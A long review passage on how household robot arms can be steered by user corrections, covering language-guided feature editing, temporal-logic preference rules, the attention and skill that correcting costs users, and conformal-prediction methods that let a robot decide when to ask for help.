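The robot may not need to ask for a reason if the user volunteers one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from MIT and New York University, presents FLEX, which uses a language model to revise the robot's list of features after a typed correction. Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, told MIT News that "there is some higher-level intention behind the words that you say" (Chu, 2026, *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*).

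When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX edits the robot's features in up to three ways. It first checks whether the current features cover the complaint and, if they don't, writes code for a new one, such as distance to the laptop. It then infers a broader intent and widens any feature that fits, so that distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronics. Finally, it checks each feature and removes those that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a wooden bowl. The robot learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations, because the sentence shows what matters but not how much.

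The researchers tested FLEX on seven scenarios in a simple grid world, each requiring a different combination of edits. They scored the resulting motion from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while a method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59 and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so FLEX's approach of dividing the job into steps made the results much more consistent.

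The researchers then simulated an arm carrying coffee near electronics, a lit candle near paper goods and a bowling ball near breakable objects. FLEX found the right objective after one or two of five successive corrections, each involving different objects, and kept it through the rest. Twelve people typed their own corrections while watching the simulated arm, and rated FLEX significantly higher than both single-edit methods for understanding their intent. Its advantage in ease of use was not significant. In a separate test, the researchers combined these typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended objective.

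Of the four readings of the push, the sentence about the laptop rules out "keep to the left" and "slow down", but it leaves open whether the user wants the robot to avoid the phone. To decide, FLEX uses the language model's general knowledge that liquids damage electronics. This is a sensible default, and it did well in the experiments because the researchers had set avoiding electronics as the goal. Someone who uses a broken phone as a coaster would want something else. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also ignores the difference between "stay away from the laptop" and "stay even further away", since it does not use language to set weights.

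Choosing how far to generalise is difficult even for ordinary preferences. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) infer a person's intent from demonstrations and apply it to new objects. Their method outperformed methods based on appearance or word meanings in tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. However, they warn that language models may vary unpredictably in how broadly they state an intent, and their system does not abstain when uncertain. One correction might therefore produce "avoid laptops" and a similar one "avoid valuables".

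Demonstrations can narrow the meaning of a vague instruction. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes an MIT system in which one language model expands an instruction using demonstration data and another selects the details that matter for the motion. If the user asks the robot to be careful and every demonstration takes a wide path around the laptop, the instruction and demonstrations together indicate more clearly than either alone that the robot should keep away from the laptop.

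### Turning the preference into rules the robot can follow

FLEX and the earlier methods express a wish as features and weights, which suits distances but not the order of events. ReStruct, the two-layer system from Pan and colleagues, writes its formal rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen always, eventually or next. "Pick the red cube first" becomes

◇(pick red ∧ ○◇ pick blue)

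which means that at some point the robot picks up the red cube and at some later point the blue one. If the policy's map of the task has only a general "pick" step, a vision-language model first divides it into "pick red" and "pick blue". For the coffee, a rule might be □(carrying coffee → not above electronics), where □ means "always". A rule for keeping to the left would look quite different, so the notation forces the software to commit to one reading. A developer could inspect that choice, though most end users would need it translated back into plain words.

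A plan can follow the rule and still be impossible to carry out. In Pan and colleagues' example, a can normally goes in the trash, but the user wants it on a shelf. If the robot grasps the can from above, as it did for the trash, its arm won't fit under the next shelf. ReStruct therefore replays a sample of the original demonstrations through the revised map, and the controller draws only on those that follow the rule from start to finish.

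In a simulated cube-stacking task, the robot followed the preference and completed the task in 98.4% of trials with this replay and 14.1% without it. In a peg-insertion task, the figures were 95.3% and 64.1%. ReStruct did much worse at pushing a T-shaped block in a set order, succeeding in 50% of trials for one preference and 34.4% for another.

Pan and colleagues measured task success separately from whether the robot respected the user's preference, and the results show how often a robot can complete a task without doing it the way the user wants. When a user stated a preference about how to pass a teapot, a real robot running π0.5 completed the task in 81.2% of trials but respected the preference in only 18.8%, while ReStruct did both in every trial.

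The replay provides evidence that the robot can carry out the rule, but not that the rule matches what the user meant. Pan and colleagues note that the results depend on the formula the vision-language model writes. If the model wrote "keep to the left" for the coffee, a feasible path over the relocated laptop could pass the replay. The system also handles only behaviours from the demonstrations and new combinations of them, so the robot may be unable to do what the user wants even when the model has interpreted the request correctly.

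### Misreadings, mistakes and harmful wishes

Better interpretation is the right remedy when the robot has misread the user. For example, if the user wants the electronics kept dry but the robot has learned to keep left, a reason or a second correction can fix the mistake. The evidence is encouraging for common preferences and a fixed list of features. It is much weaker for unusual preferences, because the experiments mostly assigned people a goal in advance. This made scoring possible but excluded cases in which the robot would have to infer what a particular person wants.

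A user can also be wrong about the situation. Someone watching through a camera may think the cup is about to hit the laptop when it is passing safely behind, and push the arm towards the edge of the table. If the robot interprets the push as the user intended, it will carry out the mistake.

Losey and colleagues allow for clumsy pushes but assume that the person knows the true objective. Their model treats errors as noise, which tends to cancel out over many corrections. If each push is typically off by 10 centimetres at random, the average of 25 pushes is off by about 2 centimetres. But if the camera angle makes the laptop look 10 centimetres closer than it is, every push is off in the same direction, so the average is too, and more corrections would only make the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

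Interpreting a correction can help with such mistakes when it reveals the user's purpose. If the robot has inferred that the user wants to protect electronics and its sensors detect a tablet under a newspaper on the left, it can predict that the push would defeat that purpose and could point out the tablet before moving. This works only if the robot has information the user lacks. Giving the user better information, such as a display of the planned path, addresses the mistake more directly. Peng and colleagues' counterfactuals similarly address mistaken beliefs about why a robot failed.

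Understanding the user better doesn't prevent harm when the user wants something harmful. Suppose a user pushes the cup away from the laptop and over a sleeping child, knowing the child is there, or a man tells the robot to carry all drinks across his housemate's side of the desk so that any spill lands on her papers. In both cases, a robot that understands the wish more accurately will do the harm more reliably.

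None of these methods has a safeguard designed for harmful requests. Losey and colleagues define the right behaviour as whatever the person's own weights favour, apart from a penalty for making that person push. Merker and colleagues include distance to a bystander as a feature, but its weight comes from the demonstrator, who could set it to zero. A language model's general knowledge might lead FLEX to resist some harmful requests because they are unusual, but it would also lead FLEX to resist harmless eccentric ones, such as using the phone as a coaster.

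Protecting other people requires limits that the user's corrections cannot change. A manufacturer or regulator could set a minimum distance between hot liquid and any person, and the robot would maximise θ·Φ(ξ) only over motions that keep that distance. In a rule-based system like ReStruct, developers could combine the user's rule with a permanent safety rule, and the software would refuse the request if no route satisfied both, though Pan and colleagues did not test this.

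Such limits suit physical dangers that sensors can measure. They are much less useful against unfairness, since the path over the housemate's papers may be as safe as any other. Judging whether that path is unfair requires knowing whose papers they are and whether she agreed. This differs from a case where two users openly disagree about what the robot should do. No experiment described here gave participants a harmful goal, so there is no evidence of how often these systems would carry one out.

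## The attention, skill and time that steering takes

Premise 5 is that giving a correction is less of a burden on the user than the alternatives, such as driving the arm by hand, recording new demonstrations or putting up with the wrong behaviour. A click takes a second or two, but before users can click on the sink, they have to be watching when the arm turns towards the microwave, realise that it is going to the wrong place and decide which input would redirect it. After the click, they have to check that the arm has changed course, and try again if it hasn't.

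### What the common measures leave out

Researchers usually measure only part of this work.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of corrections | How often the user gives an input | How long each input takes, and the time between inputs |
| Intervention steps | How many moments of the run include a command from the user | Watching, deciding and checking |
| Completion time | How long the task takes | Whether the user could do anything else meanwhile |
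| NASA-TLX | How demanding the user found the task | Which part of the work was demanding, and how that changes over weeks |

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate its mental and physical demands, how rushed and frustrated they felt, how hard they worked and how well they think they did. It is the only one of the four measures that can capture the strain of watching the robot, but it doesn't separate that strain from the rest of the workload.

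Watching can take far more time than correcting. The wheelchair user in *ChairNav* drove manually for 29 minutes out of about five hours, but had to be ready to take over the whole time. To be ready, a supervisor has to monitor the robot continuously and predict accurately what it will do next (*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025). According to *ARMADA* (2025), most systems that rely on human corrections still need someone to watch full time.

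Baraka and colleagues point out that the field has no standard measures or benchmarks for robots that learn from people. Two studies can therefore both report "less effort" even though one counted clicks and the other counted seconds of joystick use.

### How well newcomers steer

The bread-task trial by Zou and colleagues is still the most direct evidence about simple inputs. In it, the six newcomers to RoboPrompt made about as much progress as experienced users and much more than the robot made alone, but they needed more corrections because they were worse at anticipating failures.

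This suggests that people learn how to give input faster than they learn to predict the robot. The volunteers were new to RoboPrompt but not necessarily to robots. The researchers compared progress and the number of corrections, but not workload or time spent watching.

*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured more of the user's work. During a run, the user watches the robot, steps in and hands control back, just as someone steering by takeover does. The system uses these corrections to retrain a policy, so it is not steering in the strict sense.

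In HG-DAgger, the comparison method, the person controls the arm completely during a takeover. BlenDAgger instead combines the person's command with the policy's at every moment:

executed action = (1 − α) × person's action + α × policy's action

The policy's share, α, is larger when the two commands point the same way and when the scene resembles the training data. It shrinks when the person pushes harder on the controller. The software calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely control all of them at once.

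Blending could make the arm feel unresponsive, so the researchers measured how long the arm took to move roughly as the person commanded. In a simulated coffee-making task, the median was 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger and 0.15 seconds with a full takeover. A fixed half-and-half mix took 1.15 seconds.

Fourteen non-experts then tried both methods on a real arm in a single two-hour session. Their average experience of controlling a robot arm was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each person worked on one task, either putting a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds into a bag. After practising, each person did 20 trials, five for each combination of the two methods and two versions of the policy. They used a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that the user pushes and twists to move the arm.

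Smith and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are if the methods differ than if they don't. They treat a value above 3 as evidence of a difference and a value below a third as evidence against one. Participants finished successful runs faster with blending (Bayes factor 13.3) and spent fewer steps intervening (20.5). The workload result was inconclusive (0.54), so blending may or may not have made the job feel easier. One plausible explanation is that participants still had to watch the whole run, whichever method they used.

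### How skill affects the quality of corrections

Retraining on the non-experts' corrections also produced smaller gains than retraining on corrections from two of the paper's authors. With the authors' corrections, five rounds of BlenDAgger brought success to 50% on almond scooping and 70% on the cupboard task, compared with 15% and 40% for HG-DAgger. The non-experts' corrections improved the policy in both rounds of both tasks with BlenDAgger, but with HG-DAgger they reduced full success on almond scooping to zero in both rounds, which was worse than the robot did without their help.

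The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of skill. The researchers gave their real-world corrections with a virtual-reality controller, while the participants used the SpaceMouse, so the equipment may explain part of the gap. Clumsy corrections to a frozen policy also spoil only the current run, though they matter more if a manufacturer later retrains the policy on them.

Even a user who knows the task well may correct a robot badly. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised simulated robots learning three manipulation tasks. Their corrections scored worse than ordinary human demonstrations when both were compared with the actions of a well-trained reference policy. This may be because people who take over must start from whatever position the robot has got into, rather than choosing how to begin as they would in a demonstration.

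The people and the robots also tended to use different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A supervisor sees only the current motion and can't tell how the policy would have continued, so some corrections may replace one workable plan with another. In a home, such corrections would take effort from the user without making the task more likely to succeed.

Choosing a correction also takes knowledge of the robot and its surroundings. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, tested this in a browser game with 240 people, some of whom wrote requests for help on a robot's behalf while others acted on them. Helpers who could see the relevant labels or a guide to the controls succeeded 76.2% of the time, compared with 47.9% for those without this information, who also reported a higher workload. Owners know where their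 bowls go, but they may lack the knowledge to fix a jammed gripper or use an unfamiliar control.

### Noticing a mistake in time

People don't usually step in at the first bad movement. In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, they tended to take over after a period in which the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not the person was intervening.

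It is reasonable for users to wait before steering, because a robot often recovers on its own. But waiting makes steering harder. For example, a click on the sink is less likely to work once the arm is near the microwave.

A correction can come too late to help. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise simulated cars in traffic. The supervisors sometimes didn't react in time, or saw the car drifting into a mistake and waited to see whether it would correct itself. In some cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

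As with the wheelchair, late corrections also teach less about avoiding the original error. To isolate this effect, Zhu and colleagues trained versions of a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of corrective data with short, average or long delays. A program supplied the corrections because the humanoid is too hard for people to control. The version trained on long delays failed in about three times as many runs as the version trained on short ones.

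Experience affects when users step in, and earlier is not always better. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person watched four missions and could give the robot one new destination in each. The 11 novices intervened earlier than people with more experience, usually in response to an obvious sign such as the robot standing still. Experienced users gave the robot more time to solve the problem.

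The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each intervention. Help from intermediate and experienced users increased the area the robot covered compared with working alone, but help from novices did not increase it significantly. In one of the four missions, the robot did better alone than with human help. It never got stuck in that mission, and few participants noticed its one serious mistake, which was to choose a long tunnel late in the mission that it had already explored.

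The novices were also no less confident than the other users. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, the novices averaged 7.0, the experienced users 6.8 and the intermediate users 4.2. A novice therefore can't take confidence as a sign that a correction will help. The study had only five experienced users, so it gives a rough idea of how practice affects steering.

### When people notice only some errors

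The largest of these experiments measured how often people miss a mistake. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people stand beside a real robot arm and push it towards the right target whenever they thought it was going wrong. Each person supervised 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half.

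People missed 3% of the necessary corrections with the competent robot and 11% with the weak one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent robot and so overlook more of its errors. People also corrected the competent robot earlier in most conditions. But when a robot would have succeeded without help, they made unnecessary corrections in 10% of attempts with the competent robot and 2% with the weak one.

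Over 64 attempts, these rates mean that a supervisor of the weak robot missed about five of its 48 errors. A supervisor of the competent robot missed fewer than one of its 16 errors but interfered with about five attempts that would have succeeded, so nearly a quarter of that person's corrections were unnecessary. The researchers suggest that people judge a good robot more strictly than a poor one.

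This seems to conflict with the assumption of Zhu's group that people react more slowly as a policy improves, because they come to trust it. But the "competent" robot in the Yale experiment still failed one attempt in four, often enough to keep anyone alert, and participants believed they would earn more money for each success. Neither would be true in a home where the robot makes one serious mistake a week while its owner is cooking. Participants missed fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first, so practice outweighed any fatigue, but the experiment can't show whether that would last for a month.

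### Users with motor impairments

People who can't easily use their arms have some of the most to gain from a household robot, but they may find it much harder to give corrections. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the inputs available to them as low-bandwidth, noisy and tiring, which often makes it impractical for them to control a robot arm entirely by themselves. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) lists hands-free options including brain-computer interfaces, eye trackers and sip-and-puff devices, which the user operates by breathing through a tube.

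Steering suits some of these inputs better than teleoperation does. An eye tracker reports a point on a flat surface, which is too little to control an arm in three dimensions but enough to select the sink in a camera image. Many of these users cannot push the arm, and sketching a path with a breath-operated switch would probably be slow. People may also have to use their eyes both to watch the robot and to command it, so the software has to distinguish a glance from an instruction.

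Slow input also leaves less time to notice a mistake. If the arm will reach the microwave in eight seconds, a user who can click in two has six seconds to notice and decide, but someone who needs seven to make the same selection has only one. A large, easy-to-use pause button might help this person more than a more expressive way to describe the motion.

Few studies test this with the people concerned. For the eye-tracking system, people with severe motor disabilities gave feedback on an early design, but the participants who operated the physical robot had no motor impairments. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) recruited people with paralysis and asked them about a robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it should notify them. They could watch videos of the robot preparing a meal and respond by speech, text or another accessible method. A hidden operator controlled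 the robot's arm. Setting preferences in advance could spare users some corrections, but the study didn't test whether they can redirect a moving arm in time.

These users also want more than reduced effort. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries compared manual control with full autonomy over three weeks. Autonomy took significantly less effort, yet average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

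Premise 5 treats effort only as a cost, but this result suggests that some people would rather do more of the work and keep control. Steering might suit them well, because the user makes the decisions and the robot handles the fine movements. The three-week study didn't include steering, so it can't show whether people would find a few clicks as satisfying as driving the arm. People may also want different amounts of control over different tasks. For example, someone might insist on directing each spoonful of food but be happy to leave the dishes to the robot.

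### Small groups and short sessions

| Study | People | What each person did |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 6 | Five attempts at one task on a real robot |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | 8 | Three training runs on average, in simulation |
| Smith and colleagues | 14 | 20 trials on a real robot in one two-hour session |
| Jiang, Sikka and colleagues | 27 | Four simulated missions with one correction each |
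| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 60 | 64 short attempts with a real robot in one session |

Only the smallest of these studies tested the kind of simple input that premise 4 describes. The others used continuous control, physical pushes or new destinations for a mobile robot. The study with disabled users lasted much longer, at three weeks, but it compared manual control with autonomy.

Steering could be easier or harder in daily life than it looks in a single session, because users may get better at predicting the robot or may tire of it once the novelty has gone. Baraka and colleagues note that people who teach robots can become tired or frustrated, and call for long-term evaluations because short studies don't capture how the human changes.

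### An illustration: sixty corrections a day

Suppose a household robot does 20 tasks a day and needs three corrections per task. If each correction takes ten seconds to give and check, the 60 corrections take the user ten minutes a day. If each task lasts three minutes, the user has to watch the robot for an hour, including those ten minutes. Three corrections per task is realistic for the bread task, where the averages for RoboPrompt ranged from 2.35 to 4.80, but nobody has established a figure for ordinary housework.

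Users make fewer corrections if those corrections have a lasting effect. The table applies the two reductions that Zou's group achieved by retraining. It also includes a hypothetical case in which half of all corrections express standing preferences, such as where the bowls go, and the system stores those preferences.

| What happens to corrections | Corrections per day | Time correcting | Time watching |
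|---|---|---|---|
| None lasts | 60 | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Retraining removes 44% | 34 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The system stores half of them | 30 | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Retraining removes 82% | 11 | 2 minutes | 60 minutes |

The last column doesn't change because the user can't tell in advance which tasks will go wrong. If 11 corrections were spread randomly over 20 tasks, about 12 tasks would need no help and eight would need some. A user who left the room would miss the mistakes in those eight. For a 95% chance of a whole day without corrections, the robot would have to need no more than about one correction per 390 tasks. Until it is that reliable, the user has to keep watching, accept some mistakes or use a robot that can call for help.

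Counting the time spent watching changes how steering compares with the alternatives in premise 5. An hour of watching with ten minutes of clicking is probably less tiring than an hour of teleoperation, though no experiment described here has compared them over a full day. Steering may save an able-bodied user little or no time over doing the housework by hand, but the same hour could be well worth spending for someone who can't do the housework unaided.

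### Does light feedback just spread the work out?

Erdem Bıyık, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (2025) that each piece of simple feedback, such as a rating or a choice between two motions, carries little information. A robot may therefore need even more interactions to learn from simple feedback than from demonstrations, and so many interactions would be impractical for ordinary users.

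A robot that learns only from choices between two motions needs at least ten answers to identify one of 1,000 possible preferences, even when every question halves the possibilities (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Badly chosen questions or mistaken answers increase the number. The user has to watch two motions for each answer, so ten comparisons of 30-second motions would take ten minutes.

Bıyık offers several ways to reduce the number of rounds. One is to have the robot estimate how much the possible answers to each question would reveal about the user's preferences, then ask the question expected to reveal the most. This made learning ten times as data-efficient as the methods available at the time. Another is to let users comment on a motion in words. A user who says "cut the slices larger" has to watch only one motion, and also reveals which aspect of it matters. Learning from such comments took nearly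 half as much time as learning from comparisons.

The most ambitious reply is to learn from the moments when the user does nothing. *MILE*, a method from Bıyık's group, models the probability that a person intervenes roughly as

P(intervene) = Φ(*V*_person − *V*_robot − *c*)

Here *V*_person is the value of what the person would do, *V*_robot is the value of what they expect the robot to do, and *c* is the physical or mental effort of intervening. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. If someone is present and doesn't intervene, the robot can infer that its action was probably good enough, so the user provides information throughout the run with no extra input.

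This works only if the software has a good estimate of *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person's action is better than the robot's by 1. When *c* is 0.5, the person intervenes 69% of the time. If they are tired and *c* rises to 2, they intervene only 16% of the time. Software that still assumed 0.5 would mistake many of the tired person's failures to intervene for approval. Even attentive people can mislead the software this way. In the Yale experiment, those supervising the weak robot let 11% of its errors pass. The user must also be present and watching, so the method makes better use of that time but doesn't reduce it.

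The objection applies differently to a frozen policy. A click on the sink only has to select one motion, not teach the robot anything, so a single click may be enough each time. Light feedback therefore adds the least work for choices that vary from day to day, which the user would have to state anyway, and the most for mistakes that keep recurring.

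## Letting the robot decide when to ask

In the household example, the user watched the robot for an hour a day to give ten minutes of corrections. Software can do some of this watching by checking motions before the robot carries them out and alerting the user only when the check is inconclusive. This works only if the software can detect when its checks are unreliable.

### Verifiers that choose without a person

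*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents Forewarn, which picks a motion by predicting how each candidate would turn out. The policy samples 100 motions, and software groups them into six. A world model, which has learned what follows from a robot's actions, predicts the result of each of the six. A vision-language model then describes each result in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", and chooses the description that best fits the instruction.

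On a real arm, Forewarn raised success from 30% to 80% at serving a cup of water, from 20% to 70% at picking up a bag of chips without crushing them, and from 10% to 70% at putting a fork in a bowl. The researchers changed the cup instruction to mention oil on the handle, which made the rim the right place to grasp. Forewarn still succeeded in 80% of trials. A simpler classifier, trained to label predicted results as successes or failures, fell from 80% to zero. Describing predicted results in words evidently helped the system cope with new instructions. Each decision took 3.7 seconds.

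Other verifiers judge motions by their geometry. In VLS, from Liu and colleagues, a vision-language model writes the scoring program. Steering with VLS improved the success of several vision-language-action models by up to 13% on simulated tasks with altered layouts and instructions. Zhang and Shah compare motions with a path drawn at the start of the task, and report average gains of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots.

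With these systems, nobody has to choose a motion during a run, but some require a lot of human work beforehand. For each task, Forewarn's developers recorded 250 robot runs in addition to the policy's 100 demonstrations, and wrote the training descriptions by hand. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) describes a method that also requires a person to supervise the robot's practice runs and label each one as a success or failure.

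A verifier can also be overconfident. Zhang and Shah's system always executes the candidate with the highest score, even if all five are bad. Forewarn assumes that the policy has proposed at least one suitable motion and leaves detecting the exceptions to future work. When an instruction is vague, several motions may fit it equally well, but the verifier still picks one.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, by Jessie Yuan, Yilin Wu and Andrea Bajcsy, measured this with a version of Forewarn that could also reject every option. A real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty". It succeeded in 80% of trials with clear instructions but only 50% with vague ones, and in 40% of the vague trials it went ahead with a motion that failed. In a simulated task, the same verifier instead asked for unnecessary help in 60% of trials with vague instructions.

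### From ten motions to a few options

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy propose Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), which extends Forewarn. At each stage of a task, such as grasping or placing, the robot can act, ask the user a question, or request a takeover.

UPS starts by sampling ten motions. One action chunk is usually too short to show which bin the cup is heading for, so the software alternates between the policy and a world model until the end of the stage. The policy generates a chunk, the world model predicts the camera images that would follow, and the policy generates its next chunk from the last predicted image. A vision-language model then describes each predicted result, and the software merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". In the cup task, ten motions might reduce to "left bin", "right bin" and "none of the above".

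The vision-language model also estimates the probability that each option is correct. Asking for these probabilities directly gives overconfident answers, so UPS first has the model list what the user might have meant. It then combines two estimates, the probability of each meaning θ given the instruction *L*, and the probability of each option *y* given that meaning:

P(*y*) = Σ_θ P(*y* | θ) P(θ | *L*)

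Suppose the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten motions lead to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model gives that hole a high probability. When it first has to consider what the request could mean, it includes the possibility that the user is left-handed, which moves some probability to "none of the above".

### Setting the threshold

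These probabilities may still be wrong, so UPS needs a rule for when an option is too likely to ignore. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that derives such a rule from labelled examples. For the cup task, the researchers collected 80 examples, half with clear instructions and half with vague ones, and labelled the correct option or options at each stage. Each example gets the score

κ = 1 − min P(*y* | *x*ᵢ)

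where *x*ᵢ is the information available at stage *i*, and the minimum runs over every stage and every correct option. A high score means that the model gave a correct option a low probability at some point in the task. The score uses the worst stage because errors accumulate. If the robot were right 85% of the time at each of two stages, and the errors were independent, it would get both right only 72% of the time.

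With *N* examples and a permitted error rate ε, the threshold *q̂* is the score in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting up from the smallest. For 80 examples and 85% coverage, this is ⌈81 × 0.85⌉ = ⌈68.85⌉ = 69. Suppose the 69th smallest score is 0.70. The robot then keeps every option that satisfies

1 − P(*y* | *x*) ≤ 0.70

which means every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

This guarantees that the set contains all the correct options with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If a new case comes from the same source as the 80 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 69/81 chance, or about 85.2%, of falling among the lowest 69. When it does, every correct option has a probability of at least 0.30 at every stage, so none is left out. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate,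 but a poor model requires larger sets, so the robot asks more questions.

The following table uses invented probabilities to show what the robot does with this threshold.

| Instruction | Where the sampled motions lead | Left (clean) bin | Right (dirty) bin | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use the dirty bin" | Both bins | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Puts the cup in the right bin |
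| "Put the cup in a bin" | Both bins | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | Asks which bin |
| "Use the dirty bin" | Left bin only | 0.08 | not available | 0.92 | Requests a takeover |

If the user answers "the dirty one", the software rewrites the instruction and scores the options again. The answer settles which bin to use this time, but it may not reveal the user's reason.

When only "none of the above" remains, the user drives the arm with a desktop controller. Some requests will always end this way. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) gives the example of asking a robot that can only pick up and place things to pour from a cup. UPS records how the user's actions differ from the policy's and trains a small added model to reproduce the difference, while the base policy stays frozen. On later runs, half of the sampled motions can use the added model and half come from the base policy alone, which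 helps the robot keep its existing skills.

### How much help the robot requested

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy compared UPS with HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to intervene, and with EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when several versions of the policy disagree. For each run, they measured the share of steps in which a person intervened.

| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger (person decides) | EnsembleDAgger (disagreement decides) |
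|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Inserting a block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut on a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

EnsembleDAgger probably requested so much help because disagreement doesn't always mean failure. Two versions of a policy may grasp a cup differently and both succeed. UPS avoids such requests by judging the results of the motions instead.

The comparison with HG-DAgger is harder to interpret because the researchers counted each question as one step, since answering is easier than driving the arm. Forewarn's arm ran at 15 steps per second. At that speed, an answer that takes five seconds would count as a fifteenth of a second. In a 20-second run, the question would take up a quarter of the time but add only 0.003 to the intervention rate.

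The rates also leave out the time users spend watching the robot. An HG-DAgger user has to watch the whole run. A UPS user can do something else until the robot asks for help, so the saving may be much larger than the table suggests. For inserting a block, where the rates are 0.05 and 0.06, almost any saving would have to come from less watching, which nobody measured.

Success rates in the cup task show what the questions and takeovers achieved. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

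| Method | Clear instructions | Vague instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 35% | 35% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% |
| UPS with questions, after learning from takeovers | 90% | 80% |
| HG-DAgger, after learning from takeovers | 50% | 55% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after learning from takeovers | 40% | 50% |

Asking questions helped mainly when instructions were vague, though a difference of 15 percentage points is only three trials. In the simulated task, asking raised success with vague instructions from zero to 55%, while success with clear instructions fell from 65% to 60%.

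All three learning methods used the same number of takeovers, but the two DAgger versions ran without a verifier. Much of the third method's advantage may come from checking ten motions before acting, so the DAgger versions' lower success doesn't show that takeovers requested by the robot make better training data than takeovers chosen by a person.

### KnowNo: asking about plans

The method comes from KnowNo, which *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied to robots that use a language model to plan. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then removes the unlikely options, and the robot asks for help if more than one remains. For example, if someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot can ask which to use rather than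 risk starting a fire with the metal one.

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. With a target of 85%, a mobile robot in an office kitchen chose a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. UPS addresses this gap by building its options from motions the policy has proposed, so "none of the above" can indicate a missing skill as well as a missing plan.

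The two methods also treat multiple correct answers differently. If the user would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite, KnowNo's guarantee requires only one of them to be in the set. UPS requires both, so that the robot doesn't guess at an unstated preference. This protects users who have a preference but means more questions for those who don't.

KnowNo's guarantee can require frequent help from the user. In the office kitchen, the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. In a food-sorting task with several steps and a target of 75%, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it chose correct plans in only 41%. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, tested without the physical robot, the system still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the user makes most of the decisions, and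 a robot that asked every time would also satisfy it.

### What the guarantee assumes

**Accurate predictions and descriptions.** UPS calibrates the choice between descriptions, so its guarantee assumes that each description matches what the robot will do. In Forewarn's tests, descriptions were correct for 87% of motions in the cup task and 75% in the bag task. Describing the actual outcomes instead of predicted ones raised these figures only to 92% and 77%, so many of the errors came from the wording. Forewarn's developers still traced most of the system's failures to the world model.

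Some outcomes are also invisible to a camera. Wu, Si and colleagues, whose steering method combines vision and touch, point out that images alone can't show whether a robot is about to squeeze liquid out of a pipette on the way to the cup. Other outcomes are hard to predict. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that steering can become unreliable when it depends on a single expected outcome but the actual outcome is uncertain. Forewarn, for example, uses only the most likely prediction for each motion.

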